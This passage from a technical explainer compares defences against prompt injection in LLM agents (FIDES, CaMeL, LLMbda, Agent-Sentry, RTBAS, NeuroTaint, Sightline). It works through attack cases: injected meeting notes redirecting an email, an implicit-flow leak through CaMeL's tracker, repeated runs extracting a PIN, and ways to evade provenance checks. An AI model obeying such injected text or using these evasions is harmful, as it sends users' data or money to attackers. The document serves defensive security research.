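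Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but it has to leave reading the notes to the quarantined model. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

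The dual-model design protects control flow (which steps the agent takes) but not data flow (the values passed between steps). Its variables hide text without recording where the text came from.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted results from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to the variables. Its planner sends the conversation to the model and turns the model's replies into tool calls. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the result's label with the label of the conversation so far. If adding the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise, the model reads the result directly. The planner compares labels field by field, so the model might read an email's trusted timestamp while the subject and body stay hidden.

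The table traces the integrity labels through the supplier task, with T for trusted and U for untrusted. In this example, the deployer has labelled the contact list trusted.

| Step | Conversation's label if the model reads everything | What the model reads in FIDES | Conversation's label in FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | T | The request | T |
| The agent fetches the page | U | A variable name | T |
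| The agent gets a summary | U | A second variable name | T |
| The agent looks up the manager | U | The address | T |
| The agent calls send_email | U, so the policy blocks the call | Nothing new | T, so the policy allows the call |

A tool called query_llm produces the summary by running a separate model, which has no tools, on the contents of a variable. The summary goes into a new variable labelled U because it derives from the page. Just before the email is sent, the planner replaces the variable name with the summary, so the call has a trusted recipient and an untrusted body.

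A policy engine then checks the call. One policy requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted. A less strict version for messages requires only the call and the recipient to be trusted, so the body can be untrusted. A confidentiality policy requires that everyone who would receive an argument be allowed to read it. A deployer can also combine trust and confidentiality labels. For example, Microsoft describes a policy for a chat tool that allows any message the agent composed in a trusted context, since no injection can have prompted it. In an untrusted context, the policy allows the message only if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content, and otherwise requires a person's approval.

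FIDES labels the call and each argument separately, so it can express the distinction between recipient and body that PACT relies on. Fan and colleagues' reimplementation is therefore a poor guide to what the published design can do. However, Costa and colleagues say that the policies in their own tests do not check tool arguments.

#### When the next step depends on the page

Suppose the user wants the email sent only if the supplier has raised its prices. The planner now needs information from the page. It can call a tool named `inspect`, which shows the model the variable's contents, but this makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy will block the email.

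In FIDES, the planner can send query_llm a question and require a true-or-false answer. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, guarantees that the answer has this form. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so the planner receives an untrusted Boolean instead of untrusted text of any length. The deployer can write a policy that allows an untrusted Boolean to influence an email. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a Boolean carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options carries at most three.

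A one-bit answer is too short to carry an injected instruction, but controlling that bit may be all the attacker needs. The supplier writes the page and can make the answer come out either way. The harm depends on what the user attached to each answer. It is slight if the answer determines whether a manager gets an email, but serious if it determines whether the agent deletes an archive.

Costa and colleagues define the boundary between these tasks precisely. Let D be the set of states that the stored data might be in. For each state d, let t(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final response, that would complete the task. The task is data independent if

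⋂ t(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. Summarising the page and emailing the summary is data independent, because the planner can pass along the same variables whatever the page contains. Emailing only after a price rise is data dependent. A planner that passes variables without ever looking inside them can complete only data-independent tasks. Bounded answers add the tasks whose possible next steps the planner can list beforehand.

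Tasks such as "read this file and do what it says" still fail. Many tasks in the banking part of AgentDojo have this form, and Costa and colleagues class 43.8% of the tasks there as data dependent. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment that the file requests. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behaviour, which is fair for security, but the user did ask for the payment.

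Hiding text can also lead the planner to guess. In one banking task, the user wanted her password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could read the amounts and dates, but the subject of the suspicious transaction was hidden in a variable. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject. No untrusted text influenced the decision, so the change violated no policy.

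#### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES protects confidentiality by enforcing explicit secrecy, which means that changing secret data must not change the publicly visible effects of the sequence of tool calls that a run made. Formally, if g is the combined effect of that sequence on the stored data, and two starting states d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also agree on everything public.

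The definition does not cover what an observer learns from the sequence of actions the agent chooses. If an agent emails a colleague only when a confidential salary exceeds some amount, the email's arrival reveals something about the salary even if the text is harmless. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because, they argue, full noninterference would come close to banning every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

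The guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the planner and policy engine work as specified. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the models are trustworthy, and they treat the model as deterministic in the formal analysis. A third-party tool with instructions hidden in its description would violate the assumption about tool descriptions.

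FIDES doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either, such as the planner picking the wrong contact. The isolated model may also follow an instruction in the page to leave the summary empty. A policy that required the email body to be trusted would block that email, but it would also block every other emailed summary of a web page.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the page

CaMeL fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that pointed out the problem with Bob's address. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For the supplier email, the program might look like this, adapted from an example that Willison gives:

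```
page = fetch_page(supplier_url)
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise [page]", output_schema=str)
manager = look_up_contact("manager")
send_email(recipient=manager, subject="Supplier summary", body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one statement at a time and works as follows.

1. It fetches the page and records the website as the source of the variable page.
2. It has a quarantined model, which has no tools, summarise the page. It records that summary derives from page, so the summary is untrusted too.
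3. It looks up the manager and records the contact list as the source of manager.
4. Before it sends the email, it checks the recorded origins against the policy for send_email. The recipient comes from the contact list, so the email may go.

The tags that hold this information are called capabilities, and they can also record who may read a value. They fix the flaw in the dual-model design. When the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the meeting notes, the address inherits the notes' origin. If the policy doesn't already accept that address, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message. The program can require the quarantined model to return a correctly formatted email address, but that doesn't ensure the address is Bob's.

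An attacker's text can't add a tool call to a program that was complete before the text arrived. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimate that this alone defeats about two-thirds of the attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests, because those attacks need a step that the program doesn't contain. But they found that when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policy checks switched off, an instruction injected into the file succeeded.

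A deployer has to trust the interpreter, the labels on the tools' results, the policies and the privileged model's reading of the request. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who face too many approval requests will start approving everything. A side benefit is that the company hosting the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's mail or files. The quarantined model can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer.

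CaMeL's programs can branch on what the agent reads, but only to steps that the privileged model included in advance. If the user says "look into this supplier and follow up anything odd", the useful next step depends on text that nobody has read when the privileged model writes the program. FIDES has the same difficulty with untrusted text, but it chooses one call at a time, so it can react to trusted results. If the contact list returned two managers, the FIDES planner could ask the user which one she meant, whereas CaMeL's privileged model would have had to plan for that possibility.

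### How a branch that never runs can reveal a secret

Both designs rely on a tracker that attaches the right label to every value. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracker can label a value public even though the value reveals a secret. They examined the tracker while developing LLMbda, a lambda calculus for agents (a very small programming language built from functions and precise enough for mathematical proofs).

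In the example, an agent manages a bank account, and a program tries to reveal to an outsider whether the balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious version, in which the program sends an email inside a branch that depends on the balance. The version that CaMeL does not block uses two helper variables, tmp and rich. The table shows one way to write it and the results for a high and a low balance.

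| Statement | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Set tmp and rich to true | Both are public | Both are public |
| If the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to false | Runs, so tmp is false and secret | Doesn't run, so tmp stays true and public |
| If tmp is true, set rich to false | Doesn't run, so rich stays true and public | Runs, so rich is false and public |
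| If rich is true, send the email | The email goes out | Nothing happens |

The error is in the third row. When the balance is high, `rich` stays true because of a secret, but CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs, and this assignment didn't run. The variable therefore keeps its public label, and the email passes the check. Fenton described this trick in 1974, and Denning's 1976 paper contains a version in ordinary code. It exploits implicit flows, which Denning distinguished from the copying of data.

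An outsider can't simply insert these lines, because CaMeL's privileged model writes the program from the user's request, which wouldn't call for them. The example therefore shows a gap in the guarantee rather than a working attack on an agent. But a harmless program can have the same structure. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the manager by default and changes it to the finance director if the page mentions an invoice. If the page doesn't mention one, the line that changes the recipient doesn't run, and a tracker with this flaw would treat the recipient as independent of the page, even though the page helped determine it.

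A standard remedy is to stop the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. With a high balance, the program above would stop at its second statement. LLMbda applies this rule to the agent's conversation with the model, so its interpreter stops a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside such a branch. The remedy also stops some harmless programs, and stopping can itself reveal one bit about the secret.

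Leaking one bit per run may be tolerable, but CaMeL's design lets a program leak many. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the tracker starts another attempt without the labels from the last one. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A four-digit PIN would take at most 14 yes-or-no answers. CaMeL censors error messages because they could carry information between attempts, but this comes with no formal guarantee.

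Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL's interpreter treats untrusted values as trusted once a program inserts them into a text template. This may matter more in practice than the branching example, because programmers often insert values into templates. A program that built the manager's address from a name in the contact list and a domain on the supplier's page could accidentally lose the record that the domain came from that page.

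### What LLMbda's noninterference theorem covers

In LLMbda, every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model, and every rule of the language propagates these labels. Programs can copy a conversation, work in the copy and discard it, or clear the conversation. A programmer can use these ordinary operations to separate privileged models from quarantined ones.

The main theorem concerns an observer who may see only some of the data. Take two starting states that differ only in what the observer may not see. Because a language model samples its answers, each state leads to a range of possible outcomes with different probabilities. Write μ and ν for the probabilities of what the observer sees in the two cases. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or a check halts them. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists with

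μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome, where the total of ω is at most 1.

Suppose that with one secret the agent sends an email with probability 0.6 and sends nothing with probability 0.4. With another secret, the theorem permits probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, with a 0.1 probability of never finishing, because ω can be 0.6 and 0.4. It rules out 0.3 and 0.7, because ω would then have to be at least 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1. So a secret may influence whether a run finishes, but it can't otherwise change what the observer sees. Garby and colleagues also prove that the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the permitted example, the distance and the average are both 0.05.

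This covers the influence through branches that explicit secrecy leaves out. It holds for every program in the language, including those that the model writes and the agent then runs, regardless of what an attacker gets the model to write. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer. They also proved that the interpreter that calls the model follows the language's rules, assuming that the model's answers have the probabilities given in their mathematical description.

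To use the theorem, a developer still has to label the sources correctly and put a check at every sink. In the formal model, all data sources are inside the program, so the proof does not cover the connection to a real mail server or bank.

The integrity guarantee also doesn't cover endorsed values, whose integrity labels have been deliberately raised. A second theorem establishes that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. LLMbda limits the damage to integrity by never letting an endorsed value be more trusted than the code that endorses it, so code assembled from untrusted text can't make anything trusted.

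In Garby and colleagues' agent, the privileged model can include endorsements in its plan. In the one task where an attack succeeded, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file's contents, so the agent paid the attacker. Removing the endorsement would block the attack, but it would also block a legitimate payment. Labels that record only that a value came from the file can't distinguish the two payments, because the user had asked the agent to pay whomever the file named.

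### Adoption in products

Microsoft has released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), the feature is experimental and developers have to switch it on. Once enabled, it hides untrusted results in variables by default and can send calls that violate a policy to a person for approval. It checks each call against one combined label for everything the model has read during the run. This is coarser than the design in the research paper, which labels each argument separately.

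If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public, which is a risky default. In the supplier task, an unlabelled tool for fetching pages would give the supplier's text the same standing as the user's request, so the framework would let the email through when it should hold it back. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

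GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental label tracking, which users turn on with a setting called FIDES_IFC. According to Microsoft, it keeps one label for the conversation and so far enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. That server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and attaches labels only if the user's configuration requests them. It marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Trusting everything in a private repository is questionable, since an employee may have pasted in a stranger's bug report.

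Microsoft adds that GitHub's agentic workflows make similar labelling choices to enforce information-flow control. By 2026, at least one major vendor had put these ideas into tools that developers could install, though the features were optional and experimental in the Agent Framework and Copilot CLI. The announcements don't give the number of users, and they aren't evidence of what other vendors had adopted.

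Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply their own, but for each tool, someone still has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from the arguments to the results, and write or choose a policy. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests deriving the rules from the tools' own hints about whether they are read-only or destructive. Those hints often disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's draft register, so a deployer who takes the shortcut should still check by hand the tools that can do the most damage.

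## Estimating origin when the model has rewritten the data

FIDES and CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, so developers have to design the agent around that separation. Many existing agents are simpler, with one model that reads everything in a single shared context. Full labelling blocks too many of such an agent's actions, because once it reads a single web page, every later call counts as untrusted. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that asking users to confirm all those calls would only tire them.

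A developer can instead estimate which parts of the context a call depended on and give the call only the labels of those parts. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied model calls in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the values inserted into the prompts never reached the output. An estimator has to identify these values without dropping the labels of the values that did reach it.

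The difficulty of estimating the data's origin depends on how much the model has rewritten it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) sorts the possibilities into five levels. The table applies these levels to the supplier task and lists, for each one, the simplest kind of method that can still find the source.

| What survives of the input | Example | What can still find the source |
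|---|---|---|
| The exact words | The page's address becomes the recipient | Searching for the same string |
| The meaning, in other words | The email body translates a paragraph of the page | Comparing meanings |
| The main points | The email body is a two-sentence summary | Comparing meanings, passage by passage |
| A single signal | The page's mention of an invoice decides who gets the email | Testing what happens without the page, or looking inside the model |
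| Nothing | The agent ignored the page | No source to find, so the label can go |

Researchers usually score such estimates by precision, the share of reported flows that are real, and recall, the share of real flows that the tool reports. The F1 score combines the two. When language models assigned the levels and the tracker dropped the labels of inputs that left no trace, F1 reached 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for a tracker that propagated every label. This approach requires at least one extra model call per input. *Sightline* estimates that similar labelling takes about 13 seconds and costs about 4 cents for one model to judge one input, which is slow and expensive to do before every tool call.

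### Matching values

The approach that needs the least computation looks for the same value in two places. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) does this using a graph of the whole run, whose nodes are the user's request and every tool call. If one node supplied an argument of another, an arrow labelled with the argument's name runs from the first to the second. In the supplier task, an arrow labelled "recipient" runs from the contact lookup to send_email. Each argument also has a derivation type, which records whether the model copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it.

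Agent-Sentry gets this information from the agent's own model. It adds required fields to every tool's description for the source and derivation of each argument, then removes them before the tool runs. This makes it easy to add to an existing agent. However, an attacker who has taken control of the model can influence what it reports, so Agent-Sentry checks the reports. For example, if the model reports that it copied a recipient's address from the user's request, Agent-Sentry looks for the address there. It also searches every earlier untrusted result for the value, whatever source the model named.

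String searches can miss the true source or match a false one. If the page spells out the address in words and the model assembles it, the search finds nothing because the finished address isn't on the page. If the page prints the manager's real address, the search finds a match even when the agent took the address from the contact list. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce but don't eliminate dependence on the model's own account.

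Unlike the individual matches, the graph shows how a value travelled. Agent-Sentry counts how many untrusted results in a row a value passed through. Two or more suggest laundering, for example when a web page sends the agent to a shared file that specifies the recipient.

A classifier trained on earlier runs uses 17 features of the graph to label each action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. A second version replaces the classifier with rules built from eleven hand-written tests. Both versions check ambiguous actions against a list of known values. If an action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request.

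The results depend heavily on which runs the system has already seen. Sequeira and colleagues generated a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs. They also recorded 670 runs of the hand-written tasks in AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn.

| Runs used to fit the system | Runs used to test it | Version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks' runs, held out in turn | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
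| Generated tasks | Hand-written tasks | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Generated tasks | Hand-written tasks | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Four-fifths of the hand-written tasks' runs | The remaining fifth, in turn | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| All the hand-written tasks' runs | The same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, where Agent-Sentry had already seen every run in the test. The researchers defend this by saying that the rival systems' policies also drew on the whole benchmark. That may make the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests. The second and third rows are a better guide to that, and their results on harmless work are much worse.

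Part of the drop comes from requests such as "read payments.txt and pay the bill". The account number comes from an untrusted file whether the bill is genuine or forged, so both graphs look the same. The language model judges the remaining cases by looking for commands hidden in ordinary content. Sequeira and colleagues concede that it won't reliably stop a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

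Rewording the injected instruction made little difference to Agent-Sentry, which blocked 90.8–92.3% of attacks across three standard phrasings. This is consistent with a method that relies mostly on paths rather than wording. However, none of the phrasings was an attempt to disguise the path.

PACT's automatic version combines matching with other methods. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the resolver works out where an argument came from in this order:

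1. It looks for an exact match with an earlier value.
2. It applies rules for transformations that it can recognise with high confidence.
3. It asks a language model to classify whatever remains.
4. If confidence is low or the argument is authority-bearing, it falls back on the less trusted label.

On 20 real tools, the resolver got the provenance right 77.4% of the time. The harm from an error depends on its direction, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. If the resolver marks the manager's address as coming from the web page, the user loses a legitimate email, but if it marks the page's address as coming from the user, the summary goes to a stranger. Fan and colleagues report that provenance errors mainly affected chains that led from the web to an email, as in the supplier task. They name "output-trust over-labeling" as the most important remaining failure, which presumably means giving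 a tool's output more trust than it deserves.

PACT reached 100% security on AgentDojo with the three strongest of the five models tested, despite the resolver's error rate. The fallback in the fourth step helps by blocking the call in many uncertain cases. Across the five models, PACT completed 2 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks than the same agents with no defence. The test was also quite easy, since only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded even without a defence, depending on the model.

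A resolver has to keep a record of more than the last step. If an agent saves a web page's text to a file and reads it back, a tracker without that record can trace the text only to the file. In a controlled test, removing PACT's tracking of origins across steps lowered its security from 100% to 80% and didn't change its utility.

### Selecting the context a call needs

Value matching reveals little about where a paraphrase came from. RTBAS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, instead divides the history into regions, each with its own labels. A screener picks the regions relevant to the model's next step, and RTBAS masks the rest from the model. The next call takes on the labels of the regions that remain. If those labels satisfy the policy, the call runs. Otherwise the user has to confirm it.

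Suppose the user has received the supplier summary and now asks the agent to book a meeting with her manager. The supplier's page is still in the history, but the booking doesn't need it. If the screener leaves the page out, the booking keeps a trusted label. Masking can't help when the call needs untrusted text. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a lamington recipe and wants the agent to buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from the recipe website, so the user has to confirm the purchase.

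Masking makes the screener's mistakes less dangerous. If the screener wrongly discards the page, the model may do the task badly without it, but the page's text can't directly influence the call. However, the screener has read the page, so an attacker's text could in principle cause it to discard a trusted note saying that the manager has a new address. The email would then go to the old address with a fully trusted label, even though the page had helped determine the recipient.

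Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and reasons about what the next step needs. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it writes each new one. It scores the influence of input token i on output token o as

score(i, o) ≈ Σ |A × ∂L/∂A|,

summed over all the model's attention heads, which are units that each calculate their own weights. A is the weight that a head gives to token i when the model writes token o, and L is the loss, a measure of how surprising the model finds token o. The product estimates how much more surprising the output would be if the model couldn't see the input.

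A model other than the agent's own can produce the scores. OPT-125m, a very small open model, scored 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls from agents running on GPT-4o and Claude. Between 74% and 86% of the scores for unrelated pairs were below 0.2. For related pairs, the share was 14% with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude. A cutoff at 0.2 would therefore have missed 44% of the real dependencies in Claude's runs, so it makes sense that the screener is a trained neural network.

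On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated a security policy and lost less than 2% of task utility while under attack. On a separate benchmark of accidental leaks, it matched an ideal labeller in which calls it ran without confirmation in all but one task. These results are good, but they depend on policies that cover the attacks and on users who refuse bad requests.

The attention screener did much worse when Xu, Li and colleagues reimplemented it as a baseline. They planted unique values in prompts and kept the 476 cases where the model copied the value word for word, which proves that the value came from the prompt. The screener found 42–77% of these, depending on the model. They trained it on their own data and used it to assign labels without masking anything, so this was not a replication. Still, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a screener trained on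 one kind of program to work on another.

### Judging influence after the run

Data can influence an agent's action without leaving recognisable text in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that announces a new policy and tells the agent to forward all messages to an outside address. When the agent later forwards a customer's message, nothing in that message resembles the policy email. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, is designed to detect this kind of influence as well as copied and paraphrased text.

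NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph from the record of a run. Each node is a tool call with its arguments, the labels of the data involved and an identifier for the session. Each edge carries a label and says how NeuroTaint detected the connection and how confident it is. When the agent saves something to memory, the labels go into storage with it, and NeuroTaint restores them when a later session reads the data. The graph supplies every source that might lie behind a call to a sink. NeuroTaint then compares each source with the call's arguments in four ways, starting with the cheapest:

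1. It adds a unique code to the source text in advance and looks for that code in the arguments.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the argument share, relative to the shorter of the two.
3. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a paraphrase can still match.
4. It splits the source into passages and compares each one, because a single malicious paragraph hardly changes the overall meaning of a long page.

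If none of these finds a connection, NeuroTaint runs a causal test. It copies the history, replaces the source with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

NeuroTaint's causal test relies on the judge's prediction of what the agent would have done, because nobody reruns the agent. The judge also assigns its own confidence score, which is uncalibrated. The test removes only one source at a time, so it can miss an instruction that an attacker plants on two pages. The agent would still obey either page if the other were removed, so the judge could correctly clear each one.

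Xu, Li and colleagues proved that removing single passages fails in this way when the copies are interchangeable. They also measured a related effect by testing how well removing one passage distinguishes a value the output used from an unrelated distractor. With one copy of the value in the prompt, the method ranked the right passage higher 93–97% of the time. With two more copies, this fell to 54–69%, where 50% is chance.

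The order of NeuroTaint's tests causes a different problem in the supplier task. The email body summarises the page, as the user wanted, so the text comparisons find a connection and the causal test never runs. If the page also made the agent send the email to the finance director instead of the manager, the audit would correctly show that the page reached send_email, but it would not detect the page's influence on the recipient.

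Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 real agent frameworks, to test NeuroTaint. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sink. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, which works out to 187 of the 200 flows found and 16 false alarms. Its F1 was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the baseline, FIDES, though in this comparison FIDES treated almost any path from source to sink as a flow.

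NeuroTaint would probably score lower elsewhere. The researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow it is meant to detect, and they labelled each scenario by the flow it was supposed to contain. Real logs would also contain far fewer flows. If only one sink call in a hundred involved a flow, about nine in ten alarms would be false at the same error rates.

The recall is easier to interpret as a count. Out of 1,000 real flows, NeuroTaint would find

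1,000 × 0.935 = 935

and miss the other 65. For an investigator who wants to know which emails a poisoned page influenced, 935 leads are very useful. For a check that decides whether payments may go out, 65 unseen flows could be 65 stolen payments.

NeuroTaint was made for investigators. It audits records offline, adding about a quarter of a second per step, and flags paths for a person to review. It can help a company discover that an agent has leaked customer data by email and trace the leak to a particular web page, but it doesn't prevent the leak.

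### Reading influence from inside the model

Sightline looks for influence in the model's own computation. Xu, Li and colleagues feed the recorded prompt and output through the model once and record how much attention the output pays to each input. For an input S, such as the text of the supplier's page, the reading by one attention head is

m(S) = Σ aᵢ, summed over the tokens i in S,

where aᵢ is the weight that the head gives to token i while the model predicts the next output token. Sightline records the average and the peak of this quantity over the output, along with the input's share of everything the head reads from the prompt. The model Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so each input gets 3,456 numbers.

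These numbers are relevant because attention is the only operation in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, that moves information between positions. The Sightline paper proves that if no chain of attention connects an input to the output, small changes to the input can't affect the output. But models also attend to a lot of input they don't use, so Sightline trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on labelled examples to learn which attention patterns indicate use.

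Many alternative methods measure sensitivity, meaning how much the output's probability shifts when the input changes slightly. This works badly when the model is confident. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote, the sensitivity is at most

√2 × (1 − p) × J,

where J measures how strongly the input moves the model's raw scores. At p = 0.999, the middle factor is only 0.001. A model that copies a recipient from the contact list with near certainty therefore gives almost no signal, even though the list determined the answer. Attention weights contain no such factor.

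Sightline then has to decide how low a score must be before it drops a label. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples. Take one real flow from each of n groups of calls and rank their scores. To miss at most a fraction α of new flows, set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 999 groups and α = 1%, k is 10, so a new flow that resembles the old ones has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the tenth-lowest score. On ordinary programs, this setting removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, while the best competing method removed 22–38%.

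The researchers also tested Sightline on an agent running on Qwen3-8B, using 120 tool-calling steps from recorded AgentDojo runs with attacks. They calibrated Sightline to miss at most 5% of flows. It removed 50.0% of the label creep, compared with 38.3% for the next-best method, at an episode miss rate of 3.9%, where an episode is one complete run. When they added a policy that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls got through.

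This is the most encouraging result for estimating origins inside a shared context, because Sightline removed many labels without letting an attack through. But 34 calls are too few to establish a low failure rate. If 8% of such attacks could get through, a sample of 34 would still show no failures about 6% of the time. The attacks were also standard ones, not adapted to Sightline. The test counted labels, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the agent could have finished.

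Sightline's miss rate also depends on how a flow is defined. Three language models judged which inputs the output reflected, and the miss rate is measured against their judgments. An influence too subtle for those models to notice would count neither as a flow nor as a miss. The planted values are independent evidence, and Sightline found all 476 of them, but word-for-word copies are the easiest flows to find.

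Sightline would be quick enough to run before each call. It takes 0.12–0.20 seconds after the model has written its output, or adds about 2% to the time the model needs to write it. Commercial models usually hide their attention weights, but an open model can read the recorded text instead. In tests that treated each of four open models as closed and had the others read its calls, accuracy scores changed by between −4.2 and +3.2 points. All four models were small, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial agents.

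### Why "no flow found" is weaker than "no flow possible"

With enforced labels, the planner can read the supplier's page only if the conversation takes on the page's label. If the labels and the software are correct, nothing on the page can determine the recipient of a call marked trusted. An estimator provides weaker assurance, because a negative result means only that it found no sign of influence above its threshold in the one run it examined.

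Xu, Li and colleagues prove that a faint reading can't rule out a flow. In one constructed example, an attention head gives an input a weight of about two billionths, yet a different value of that input would have increased the weight and changed the output. CaMeL's tracker had the same problem with a branch that never ran. If the agent changes the recipient only when the page mentions an invoice, the reading on a page without one could be almost zero, even though the page still helped determine the recipient. The researchers found no real flow with such a faint reading in their data, so this failure is probably uncommon, but the example limits what can be proved.

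Attackers are a bigger concern than unusual cases, because an estimator's error rate is an average over the examples in a test. Sightline's bound on misses holds only if new calls resemble the calls used for calibration, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them differ. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of escaping detection, as NeuroTaint's recall would suggest, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can use it against every agent with the same estimator.

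A skilled attacker would target the known weaknesses. Spelling out an address in words defeats a string search, and repeating an instruction on several pages can defeat a test that removes one page at a time. Cai and colleagues exclude attacks hidden in images and text disguised with lookalike characters from their threat model, so their recall doesn't cover those attacks. Nasr and colleagues overcame most of the defences they tested by tuning attacks to each one, but the tests of Agent-Sentry and Sightline used only standard attacks. Fan and colleagues tried 25 attacks by an attacker who knew how PACT worked, and they report that PACT handled all of them correctly. However, they report this alongside the tests that supplied the correct origins, so it is little evidence of how well the resolver estimates origins itself.

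Estimates are therefore safer for adding suspicion than for removing it. If a search finds the recipient's address only on the supplier's page, a check can hold the email on that evidence, even if the search would miss many other flows. Removing the page's untrusted label because a search found nothing is much riskier, since the search may have missed a flow. It may be acceptable for a private draft, where a mistake is easy to undo. For a payment or an email to an outsider, the label should stay unless the agent's design kept the page from influencing the decision.

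## How the record of origin goes missing

Enforced labels and estimates both depend on a record of what the agent read and did. That record may be missing a source, or it may contain both the source and the action but no link between them.

A record is omitted when the log has no entry for a source or step that mattered, such as the agent's visit to the supplier's page. It is disconnected when the entries exist but don't form a chain from the action's argument back to an identified source. For example, the log might show the visit and the email, but nothing that links the recipient's address to the page, the contact list or any other source.

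A program can find a disconnected record by following the links backwards from the argument. The record is disconnected if the links end before they reach the user, a web page or another identified source. This search can miss an omission, because the remaining links may look complete. In the SearchLeak flaw, for example, a tracker could have followed the attacker's text along an unbroken chain to the user.

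Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, gives a formal condition for a complete record. Let q be a request and e an effect, such as a sent email, and let q ≺ e mean that the record has q among the events that led to e. For every request and effect in scope, a complete record satisfies

q caused e ⟹ q ≺ e.

A complete record includes every cause of an action, but it may also contain earlier events that made no difference. Gallo combines completeness with two rules: authority never grows along the chain, and a check covers every protected effect. He then proves that a request can't make a program use privileges that the request didn't carry. But the proof assumes completeness, which the system's builders have to justify. They can't do so from the record alone, because it doesn't show which causes are missing.

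### Seven breaks and their signs

The table lists seven ways to lose the origin of the recipient's address in the supplier task.

| What went wrong | Example | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the source | The page's text arrives through a channel that the tracker doesn't cover | Often none, unless a separate log shows the missing event |
| A tool didn't report what it drew on | The contact lookup mixes the company directory with addresses from incoming mail | A result with the tool's name but no inputs |
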